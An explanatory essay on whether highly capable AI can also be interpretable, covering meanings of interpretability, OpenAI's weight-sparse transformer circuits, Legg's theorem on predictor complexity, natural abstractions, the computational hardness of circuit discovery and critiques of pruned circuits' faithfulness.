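# Can AI be both highly capable and interpretable, and how soon?

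## What would count as AI that is both highly capable and interpretable?

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an AI system produces its outputs. The word also refers to the research that aims at this understanding. The most capable AI systems are neural networks, and nobody, including the companies that build them, can fully explain how they arrive at an answer. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He wants researchers to develop something like a precise MRI scanner for AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. Whether they can do this, or could instead build powerful systems that are understandable from the start, depends a good deal on what "interpretable" and "capable" mean, and people use both words loosely.

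### Where a network's inner workings come from

A neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text split into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Other units in the layer, called attention heads, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

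Training sets the network's weights. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program runs a stretch of real text through the network and computes an error, or loss, from the probability $p$ that the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is usually $-\ln p$, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. It makes all those small changes, takes the next stretch of text, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

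People choose a neural network's layout, training text and loss function, but they don't write the procedures the trained network uses to close a quotation or add two numbers. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the trained network as a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something, such as "this token is a quotation mark", and circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out one behaviour. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI, is about circuits and makes concrete, testable claims about what happens inside networks.

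Researchers suspect that networks are hard to interpret partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can store three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane of the two activations, 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, a reading along its direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can set to zero. This works if the features seldom occur together, since when two do, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. But the first neuron's activation now depends on all three features, so its value alone doesn't reliably show which are present. A researcher who inspects such neurons one at a time will therefore find them confusing even if the network's features are orderly.

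### Four meanings of "interpretable"

People who call a system interpretable may be claiming any of the following, from the most demanding to the least:

1. Simulation: a person can hold the whole system in mind and work out what it will do with any input.
2. Look-up: a person can open any part of the system and understand what that part does, as a programmer can with a large and well-kept piece of software.
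3. Question-answering: a person can get a correct answer to any specific question about the system, even if nobody has a readable account of every part.
4. Detection: a person can find out whether the system has certain problems, specified in advance.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One test task was to close a Python list with the right number of square brackets, which is one for a flat list and two for a list whose last item is itself a list. The team cut one model down to the parts needed for this task, leaving a circuit of 7 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 4 edges (single nonzero weights between them).

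An opening bracket switches on a detector in the circuit. An attention head then averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, as a measure of nesting depth. A second attention head compares this average with a threshold, and if the average is higher, the model outputs two closing brackets. As an illustration with invented numbers, the detector reads 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. In ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1, so the model outputs one closing bracket, while two opening brackets give 0.2, so it outputs two.

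Anyone can do those sums on paper, so the circuit passes the simulation test, but the full model does not, because the circuit covers only one narrow choice between two endings. By comparison, a programmer could write a few lines of code that count brackets by adding one at every opening bracket and subtracting one at every closing bracket, and a person could simulate the whole program.

Look-up would mean picking any part of the model and finding out what it does. Gao and colleagues did find that channel 1249 carries the nesting depth, but they started from the task and worked inwards. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the team left out of its account add another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be difficult to trace without task-specific data. They are more optimistic about a simpler circuit, which closes quotation marks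 and uses 9 of the 41 edges attached to it. Look-up is therefore only partly possible even in a tiny model built to be interpretable.

The circuit can be used to predict whether the model will close a long nested list correctly. With the invented numbers, two opening brackets among twenty tokens average 0.1, below the threshold, so the model should wrongly output one bracket. A stray opening bracket in a comment above a flat list should also cause an error. Two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, so the model should wrongly output two brackets. Gao and colleagues derived both failures from the circuit and then produced them in the model. This is a strong example of question-answering, which depends on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. To check faithfulness, the team froze every node outside a circuit at its average activation,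 which left performance on the task intact. They then froze only the circuit's own nodes, which wrecked performance. They concede that this check is imperfect.

Detection requires much less. An engineer who only wants a warning when the model closes brackets wrongly could collect examples of right and wrong closings and train a small classifier on the model's activations, without knowing how the model handles brackets. But if all the wrong examples came from long lists, the classifier might well miss the stray bracket in the comment. In a large model, the specified problem would be something like deception, and the same gap between the training examples and the cases that matter would be far more worrying.

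Nobody expects simulation of a network with billions of weights, just as nobody expects it for an operating system. Researchers disagree about the other three meanings. Those pursuing ambitious interpretability want to understand a network fully, so their goal is look-up. Those pursuing pragmatic interpretability use partial understanding for specific safety tasks and judge their methods by how well they do on those tasks. They mostly settle for detection and for answers to some questions. Researchers with different goals can therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether interpretability is succeeding.

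### What "highly capable" has to mean

There are two reasonable standards for high capability. The first is roughly matching the best general-purpose systems of the day. This standard rises as those systems improve, so a fully interpretable model that only matched the best model of 2023 would no longer meet it, though it would be a major scientific achievement. The second is the ability to do research, including research on AI itself, which takes more than technical competence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data as a prerequisite for original research. Original research also involves choosing a question, designing a way to answer it and judging whether the answer holds.

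The bracket model meets neither standard, and readable models have long existed. In a linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, anyone can see what each input contributes. The question is whether a system can stay readable as it becomes able to do difficult and varied things. Gao and colleagues doubt that models trained with their method will ever reach the frontier, and they acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that defy simple description. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), a different group, report in their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that researchers have evaluated most designs of this kind only at small or moderate scale.

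A small readable model can still be evidence about large ones if what people learn from it carries over. The bracket study provides slight evidence of this, because making the list very long also caused errors in ordinary, dense models. But those dense models were about as capable as the sparse one, so the result is evidence of a similarity between sparse and dense networks and shows very little about what happens as networks grow.

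### Explaining afterwards or building it in

Post-hoc interpretability means training a model in the ordinary way and explaining it afterwards. Inherent interpretability means designing the model or its training so that people can understand how it works from the start. The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues counts a design as inherently interpretable if its readable components are a causal part of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. This excludes an opaque system that merely prints a plausible explanation next to its answer. Some designs are hard to classify because they send most information through readable components but let the rest flow through an unreadable side channel to preserve performance.

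Post-hoc methods often work on an approximation of the model, and the approximation can be wrong. A classifier can show that a model's activations contain information about a concept, but not that the model uses it. Changing a component and observing the output gives better evidence of use, but it yields many small local facts that are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. The easiest post-hoc method is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI finds this informative at present but calls full reliance on it brittle. Inherently interpretable models avoid many of these problems because the computation is itself the explanation, but the constraints that make them readable may also make them perform worse.

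We can measure how much worse an interpretable model is than an ordinary one in two ways. Let $L(C)$ be the loss that the ordinary model reaches with an amount of computation $C$, and let $L_I(C)$ be the loss that the interpretable model reaches with the same amount. The first measure is the increase in loss at equal computation, $L_I(C)-L(C)$. The second is how many times more computation the interpretable model needs to reach the same loss, which is the $k$ for which $L_I(kC)=L(C)$.

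The two measures can leave very different impressions of the same model. Loss tends to fall slowly as computation grows, following a scaling law (a fitted formula) of roughly the form $L(C)=aC^{-\alpha}$ with a small exponent. If an interpretable model needs $k$ times the computation at every size, its loss at equal computation is higher by a factor of $k^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $k=100$ that factor is about 1.26. So a model that looks only a quarter worse may need a hundred times the computation to catch up, and a company that already spends all it can afford on a training run cannot spend a hundred times as much. (For weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues put the multiplier at 100 to 1,000, for running the model as well as for training it.)

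$k$ may also change as models grow. If it shrinks, the penalty for interpretability is smaller in larger models, where interpretability matters most. If it grows, results from small models make the approach look better than it is at larger scales. If the interpretable model's loss levels off above what ordinary models reach, no amount of computation will close the gap. Post-hoc methods have no penalty on either measure because they leave the model unchanged, but they require analysis, which may not be faithful to the model.

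### Who, or what, would do the research

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher roughly a day after automated pruning. These circuits were for trivial behaviours in small models trained to be readable, so it matters a great deal how much of the work AI can take over.

In AI-assisted research, people do the research and use AI as a tool, for example to write code. In partly automated research, AI does much of the work while people set directions and check results. In fully automated research, AI systems choose the question, do the work and check the result without people. In an AI-assisted version of the bracket study, AI might have written the pruning program. In a partly automated version, AI would have proposed what each node does and run the tests, while a person decided which behaviour to study and whether the evidence was good enough. In a fully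 automated version, AI would also have come up with the idea of training sparse models.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a finer scale for this from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Partly automated research covers AL3 and AL4, and fully automated research is AL5. Anthropic says it has not reached AL5 in any AI research it measured. These ratings only make sense for fairly narrow tasks. Epoch AI says the standard American database of occupations, which describes about 1,000 jobs, is far too broad to track the automation of AI research.

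One can also grade AI's contribution by its effect. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration as AI help that is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work five times faster. Research itself may speed up by less than that, because it depends on computing hardware for experiments as well as on labour.

Even if an AI system invents an interpretability method and runs every experiment, the result could still be a model that a person can examine and understand. If the result is instead a report that people have to take on trust, the model is interpretable to another AI at best.

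There are three broad positions on who can make highly capable AI interpretable. The first is that people can do it with ordinary tools, including AI assistants. On this view, only a modest number of ideas are still missing, and human effort can keep up with the growth of the models. The second is that partial automation is necessary. On this view, people can find the right methods and recognise a good explanation, but a large network contains far more than they could ever explain themselves. Gao and colleagues lean this way when they suggest that circuits for complex behaviours may be too large to understand without automated help. The third is that only full automation will work, because the missing ideas are too many or too hard for human researchers to find in any useful time, even if machines do the routine work.

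Which position looks right depends partly on what one means by "interpretable". One can consistently think that people can manage detection largely by themselves and that look-up for a frontier model will have to wait for automated researchers. All three positions also assume that a powerful system has an explanation short enough for people to use, since otherwise neither people nor automated researchers could find one.

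## Must a powerful predictor be too complex to understand?

Interpretability research would be hopeless if every powerful system were so complicated that no usable account of it existed. Some people think a theorem by Legg shows something close to this. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proved that a program able to learn a wide enough range of patterns must itself be long. The theorem covers computer programs in general, including neural networks.

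### Legg's theorem

Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that guesses each bit from the ones before it. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. Legg gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sequence 010101... has a very low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A sequence that starts with a million coin tosses and continues with 0s almost certainly has a complexity of about a million. Predictors have a Kolmogorov complexity as well, since they are programs. Writing $K$ for complexity, Legg's theorem is that if a predictor $p$ learns every sequence of complexity $n$ or less, then

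$$K(p) > n - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$ or $p$. Legg also constructs a predictor that does the job with only slightly more than $n$ bits, so the bound is nearly exact.

The proof takes any predictor and builds an infinite sequence on which it is always wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing all the earlier bits. For example, a predictor might guess 1 first and then always guess that the last bit will repeat. The first bit is then 0. The predictor next guesses 0, so the second bit is 1, and then it guesses 1, so the third bit is 0. The result is 010101..., a very simple sequence, and the predictor gets every bit of it wrong.

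One could patch this predictor with an extra rule: if there are at least two bits and they have alternated so far, it guesses that they will keep alternating. The same construction then gives 0110101010..., and the patched predictor is again wrong at every step. Another patch would handle that sequence, but the predictor would still be wrong at every step of some other sequence.

A program for the always-opposite sequence $\omega$ needs only a copy of $p$ and a short instruction to flip its predictions, so $K(\omega) < K(p) + c$. If $p$ learns every sequence of complexity $n$ or less, then $\omega$ has complexity above $n$, because $p$ fails on it. Hence $n < K(\omega) < K(p) + c$. Letting the predictor use probabilities doesn't avoid this bound, since the sequence can always continue with whichever bit the predictor rates less likely.

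Legg also proved a limit on what mathematics can establish about powerful predictors. Any consistent set of axioms that can express statements of the form "this program learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$" has a threshold for $n$ above which it cannot prove any of them, although infinitely many are true. If there were such a proof, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes such a statement for $n$, and print the predictor. This search program needs only the axioms, some code and $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. The predictor's complexity would therefore be at most roughly $\log_2 n$ plus a constant, which for large $n$ contradicts the first theorem's requirement of about $n$. Legg puts the threshold on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms, and 1,000 bits is about 125 characters of text.

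An automated researcher that reasoned from the same axioms would run into the same limit. However, the limit applies only to guarantees of universal competence. It doesn't stop anyone from working out how a given program closes brackets, or from proving something about what it does with certain inputs. Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, which fairly describes how people develop neural networks now.

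### Does complexity rule out understanding?

Thane Ruthenis is a researcher who wants to build a model of the world that is both powerful and easy to interpret. In September 2025, a commenter on his post *Research Agenda* was much more pessimistic about this combination, arguing that Legg's theorem shows that being more capable means being more complicated. Ruthenis replied that a complex thing need not be a tangled mess. Wikipedia has a high Kolmogorov complexity and nobody could hold it all in mind, but people use it without trouble because they can find the article they want and ignore the rest. He thinks the world's complexity divides up in a similar way.

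The commenter draws too strong a conclusion from Legg's theorem. The theorem is about predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences constructed to defeat them, and nobody needs an AI system to do that. Even a trivial predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complex its beginning.

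Legg shows that a single short predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate reasonably fast, meaning that the first $n$ bits take fewer than $2^n$ steps once $n$ is large enough. After seeing $n$ bits, this predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps, keeps those whose output matches the bits seen so far, and predicts the next bit from the output of the first program left on its list. So the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute, and it's hard to see why the patterns in text or images would be that hard to compute.

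The short predictor is useless in practice, though. After only 100 bits, it would have to run about $2^{101}$ programs for $2^{101}$ steps each, which is more than $10^{60}$ steps for one guess. A practical system has to avoid most of this search by storing what it has learned, and that makes it long. So capability and complexity are probably linked in real systems, but the link comes from how much computation the search requires and how much there is to know about the world. Legg's theorem doesn't establish how strong the link is.

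Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. A telephone directory is long, but anyone can use it. Conversely, a rule that fits on one line can be hard to understand. One such rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Mathematicians tried for decades and failed to settle whether repeating this rule eventually leads to 1 from every starting number.

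Ruthenis is therefore right that the theorem leaves room for a long but well-organised predictor, but trained networks may not be organised that way. People wrote Wikipedia for readers, with titles, links and one subject to a page, whereas ordinary training adjusts a network only to lower its loss, and a jumbled network that predicts equally well has an equally low loss. Wikipedia's articles also have little effect on one another, while the parts of a network act together on every input. Even the bracket-closing circuit in OpenAI's sparse model was heavily connected to the rest of the network. The comparison with Wikipedia holds only if the world divides into parts that people can understand separately, and a network that learns about the world divides in much the same way.

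### A short program that learns something long

Arguments about whether AI can be simple often fail to distinguish the learning program from what it learns. Cole Wyeth separates them in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), an essay he labels as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support. He thinks people could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Language models already fit the first half of this picture and arguably much of the second, since a training procedure that is not very complicated produces a complicated model.

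A commenter on the essay asks whether an understandable AI's source code would include the fact that tyres are usually black. If so, it would also have to include countless other facts, and the code would become very complicated because the world is. If not, the code must describe an algorithm that learns such facts. That algorithm might be simple and readable, but so was the learning algorithm behind GPT-3, a language model that nobody considers transparent.

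So a readable training program seems to be little help to someone who wants to know what the trained system will do. Wyeth similarly doubts that starting from a short algorithm improves safety once the algorithm has rewritten itself. But he expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to safer algorithms, partly because people could then choose more wisely what the system optimises.

Wyeth's claim about noise is weaker than it sounds, because noise-like weights would be consistent with both his view and Ruthenis's. A file that is already as small as possible looks like noise, since any visible pattern could be used to shrink it further. If understanding is a kind of compression, a system that understands a great deal might also look like noise from outside. But a compressed text file looks like noise too, and the right program turns it back into readable text. Ruthenis suspects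 that neural networks are similar, and may contain neat structures that we can't get at because we don't know how to decode them.

Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program there is another that is much faster. Another commenter explains that the faster programs look up answers that the slower ones have to compute. Practical predictors are long because of a less extreme version of this tradeoff between length and speed. The theorem gives some support to Wyeth's view that algorithms become more complicated as they approach the limit of what is possible. However, the problems in Blum's proof are contrived, and they are little help in judging how close a useful AI system would be to such a limit.

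### Does the world come in parts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis says that the structure of the world leads very different learners, including people and neural networks, to tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. This is a reason to expect learned models to be orderly. John Wentworth and David Lorell are among those working on the mathematics. In Ruthenis's summary, the low-level parts of a system are independent given its high-level state, which is the information those parts all carry.

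A sealed container of gas that has settled down is a convenient example. Let $X_1,\dots,X_k$ be the detailed states of $k$ regions that are far apart, and let $T$ be the temperature. Then, to a good approximation,

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_k \mid T)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(X_i\mid T).$$

Once you know the temperature, the details of one region don't help you predict another. You can also estimate the temperature from any single region that contains enough molecules. A system trained to predict one region from another should therefore learn to compute the temperature, even if nobody has taught it the concept.

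Ruthenis argues in two ways that the world is like this much more generally. First, people understand things far larger than their working memory by breaking them into chunks, as biologists do with cells, tissues and organs. Each step is simple given the steps before it, and he infers that the world itself must have a structure that permits this. Second, the shortest complete description of the world would record shared information once, at the highest level where it applies, so a good enough compression process should find the same hierarchy.

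The success of science supports the first argument, but this evidence is biased because the sciences consist largely of what people managed to break into chunks. People also do things that they can't explain. The essay *limits to legibility* compares this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go by combining a search through possible moves with a neural network that judges positions. AlphaGo could present its search as a series of board positions, but the network's judgement depends on a huge number of past games and is, according to the essay, the more important part of the program's reasoning. Ruthenis allows that human models of the world may not be fully readable either, though he considers them readable enough.

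Even if the hypothesis is true, a network could spread a natural concept over many neurons, as happens in superposition, and researchers would need a way to find it. The network might also use familiar concepts in an unfamiliar procedure. A commenter on Ruthenis's post thought the progress on natural abstractions showed only that an interpretable model of the world might be possible in principle, and asked whether the work had produced any practical algorithms. Ruthenis offered to answer privately.

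### Equally accurate models

One can also test directly whether readable models predict less well, and people have long argued about this for simpler kinds of data. In 2016 David Gunning, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed a chart of the supposed trade-off. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, the chart ranked deep neural networks as the most accurate and least understandable of modern methods. Decision trees, which a person can read as a series of yes-or-no questions, were at the opposite end.

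Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes that this trade-off is necessary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she called the chart fictional. She argued that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of well-defined, meaningful columns. This is especially true when people can study a first model, see what is wrong with it and improve the data before fitting the next one, which is much easier with a model they can read.

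A medical case described in Nautilus gives some support to each side. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center tried several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. Neural networks were the most accurate, as the chart would suggest. But when the researchers looked at a set of readable rules learned from the same records, they found one that would send pneumonia patients with asthma home, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had been putting these patients straight into intensive care, where they did so well that the records made asthma look protective. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, which their higher scores on the hospital's records did not reveal.

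Rudin's case also rests on the fact that many datasets have many different models with nearly the same error. She, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr later argued that when this set of good models is large, it probably includes some simple ones. As a rough illustration, if there were 5,000 nearly-best models, and each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of being readable, the chance that none was readable would be $0.999^{5000}$, or less than 1 percent. The assumption that fails most easily is independence. If whatever makes a model accurate on some task also makes it unreadable, a larger set of accurate models doesn't help.

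That is a serious worry for language models. In a table of medical or criminal records, each column already means something, such as a patient's age or the number of previous arrests, so people have done much of the interpreting before training starts. A language model receives tokens whose meaning depends on the tokens around them ("bank" next to "river", for instance), and it has to construct its own features. The tables are also fairly small, and the outcomes depend on a lot that they leave out, so accuracy soon reaches a limit and many models, including simple ones, come close to it. In language there is nearly always more to learn, so the loss keeps falling as people train larger models with more computation, and small models can't catch up.

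Many equally good language models may well exist, since two training runs that start from different random weights can end with about the same loss but quite different weights. They might all be unreadable, though, because each has to store an enormous number of facts and patterns of usage. The models Rudin has in mind are mostly small enough for a person to simulate, so we can't infer much from her results about whether people could look up what each part of a language model does. She was cautious about less tidy data, telling Nautilus that explanations for networks that process images are "completely within the eye of the beholder".

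### How hard is it to find an explanation?

An explanation could exist but take too long to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed this possibility for multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of neuron layers and also a component of today's language models. One basic problem they studied is finding a set of neurons, within a given size limit, that produces a network's output on a given input when all the other neurons are removed.

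They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every large case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem is no easier for shallow networks, or if we settle for a circuit guaranteed to be within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs instead of one, the problem falls into a class that is probably harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data sometimes aren't faithful elsewhere.

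Less ambitious searches can be fast. Adolfi and colleagues give a quick method for finding a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron without which it would fail. One way is to put the neurons in some order and find a point where removing one more breaks the circuit. Halving the range with each test locates such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests. But the resulting circuit may include any number of neurons that do nothing useful.

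How much this matters is clear from a toy network in Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. It has two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six units. The first unit computes $x_2$, the next two both compute $x_1$, and the fourth and fifth both compute $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. The sixth always gives 0. The network combines all six with the same operation $\oplus$, and since equal terms cancel out, its output is simply $x_2$. The following circuits all reproduce this output exactly:

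| Units kept | Why the output is still $x_2$ | How small the circuit is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Units 2 and 3 cancel, and so do 4 and 5 | Removing unit 1 breaks it, but much of the rest is superfluous |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Units 2 and 3 cancel | Removing any one unit breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together does not |
| 2 and 4 | $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ | No part of it works alone |
| 1 | It computes $x_2$ directly | The smallest possible |

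The circuit with units 2 and 4 shares no units with the circuit that uses unit 1. Someone who found the first would report that the network compares the two inputs and then undoes the comparison, while someone who found the second would report that it copies $x_2$. Both reports would be correct about their circuits but incomplete as accounts of the network, in which all six units are active. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same difficulty in language models, where different ways of doing the analysis can produce different circuits for one behaviour, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits.

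Hadad and colleagues also show that stronger guarantees are possible but can take much more computation. They use software that can prove a circuit's output stays close to the network's across a continuous range of small changes to an image, including changes nobody tested. On standard vision networks, this produced much more robust circuits than methods that check only a sample of inputs. However, ensuring that no single component of a circuit is superfluous can take a number of checks that grows with the square of the network's size. For a million components, that could mean $10^{12}$ checks, each of which may be slow.

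None of this proves that real networks are too hard to interpret. NP-completeness concerns worst cases, and engineers routinely solve large practical instances of other NP-complete problems. Adolfi and colleagues point out that one can translate the single-input versions of their problem into a form that existing solvers accept. Trained networks might also have helpful structure that arbitrary networks lack. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often disagree with one another or find unfaithful circuits. That evidence seems weaker than they suggest, since poor methods would produce the same disagreements even in a network with plenty of structure.

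Some useful questions are easy to answer even in the worst case. For example, researchers can quickly find neurons that respond strongly to one given set of inputs and weakly to another, which is close to what detection requires. Automated researchers would face the same worst cases as people, and their extra speed would help little with a search that grows exponentially, but they might discover better shortcuts.

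The hardness results also take the network as given. Designers can instead restrict training so that it produces only networks whose circuits are small and easy to isolate. OpenAI's researchers tried to do this by forcing most of a model's weights to zero, which made the model less capable.

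## How much capability is lost when a model is made sparse enough to read?

OpenAI's weight-sparse language models are the most direct test so far of the tradeoff between readability and capability. Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary dense models of similar capability, in which nearly every weight is nonzero. But the sparse models' circuits for simple tasks are about 16 times smaller. Some researchers have since questioned how much can be learned from the small circuits, and others have looked for ways to get them with less computation.

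### Training a model with few connections

Training is ordinary except that after each update, the program keeps only the entries furthest from zero in each weight matrix (a table of the weights that connect one set of units to another) and sets the rest to zero. The model starts out dense, and the program gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Each update still covers all the weights, so a removed connection can come back if its next update is large enough to displace another.

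The models are small, typically with eight layers and a context window of 256 tokens. Their training data was Python code generated by other OpenAI models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One task requires tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, a pruning method searches for the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 percent. The method gives every node an on-off switch and trains only the switches, reducing both the task loss and the number of active nodes. Nodes that are off stay frozen at their average activation. A model's score is the number of edges in its circuits, averaged over the tasks.

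The 16-fold difference comes from pruning a sparse and a dense model that predict Python about equally well. The sparse model needs more computation to reach that capability.

### Two circuits up close

In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The sparse model's circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early neuron becomes active at an opening mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text. The model closes with a double mark if the copied signal is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

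An attention head gives each token a score $s$ and divides its attention in proportion to $e^s$. Suppose, for illustration, that the opening mark scores 10 and every other token scores 0. Even with 255 other tokens, the opening mark then gets

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+255}\approx 0.99$$

of the attention, so the signal hardly weakens with distance. The bracket-counting circuit has no such protection, because it averages over all tokens equally, and this is why long lists defeat it. The full model's errors on such lists closely followed the weakening of the depth signal.

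The published bracket circuit is a simplified version of the one in the model. In the model, another attention layer amplifies the depth signal. The team removed that layer by hand and scaled up the remaining signal to compensate. To check that this was fair, they replaced the amplification with a simple linear function, which raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 for deleting it. Still, understanding the whole model would require thousands of such judgements.

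The researchers say they are confident about the quotation circuit and reasonably confident about the bracket circuit. They could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. Commenting on Gao and colleagues' announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. He presumed these would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers also expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, even on optimistic assumptions.

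### Where the extra computation goes

At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the model's predictions worse and its circuits smaller. A larger total size improves this trade-off. A model that can place 10 million nonzero weights among a billion positions has far more choice about what to connect than one that can place them among 100 million. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability.

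However, the larger model in this example takes about ten times as much computation to run, even though it has no more nonzero weights, because the computer normally multiplies by the zeros as well. Using the extra computation to train for longer instead lowered the loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger.

Current hardware makes it hard to save time by skipping the zeros. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but about 60 trillion on its other units, which can handle scattered weights. The second rate is about a sixteenth of the first, so skipping zeros could in theory be faster once fewer than about 6 percent of the weights are nonzero. In practice, the team found a benefit only below 1 percent.

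Training is also hard to speed up. Each training step needs three large multiplications per matrix: one to compute the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to work out how each weight should change. The last multiplies two dense matrices even in a sparse model, because the program has to consider every removed connection that might be restored. Even if sparsity eliminated the other two, a third of the multiplications would remain. The researchers thought they could approximate the remaining one, but had not done so.

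They consider many of these software problems solvable, and they blame part of the inefficiency on training that leaves many neurons permanently inactive. But they argue that even specially designed chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense blocks, because the wiring that routes each weight separately takes up space. This is the main reason for their doubts about reaching the frontier. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and more efficient chips wouldn't necessarily fix that.

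They instead propose a series of readable models up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model of 2020. If the multiplier stayed the same, this would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as training GPT-3. A rich company could probably afford that now, but nobody knows whether the multiplier would stay the same.

### Does a small circuit show what the model does?

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories. On two of his three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, recognising questions, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori then found several signs that pruning can produce circuits the model doesn't use.

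He first tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. After a phrase like "when Rita went home", the circuit had to predict "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one, which the model would not be expected to do. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes.

Another task was to choose the pronoun that referred to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori's pruning examples always paired people of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. He ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 runs that did well on the examples. On sentences with two people of the same sex, many of these circuits gave the right answer almost no probability. The full model gave it 81 percent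 on average, so it can't have relied on the same shortcut.

Drori blames the pruning and says his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea. He also set inactive nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Using zeros usually made the circuits smaller, but he later suspected it made them less faithful. With averages, even choosing between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. A commenter who had seen similar problems elsewhere suggested removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes during pruning, so that a circuit can't depend on a lucky combination.

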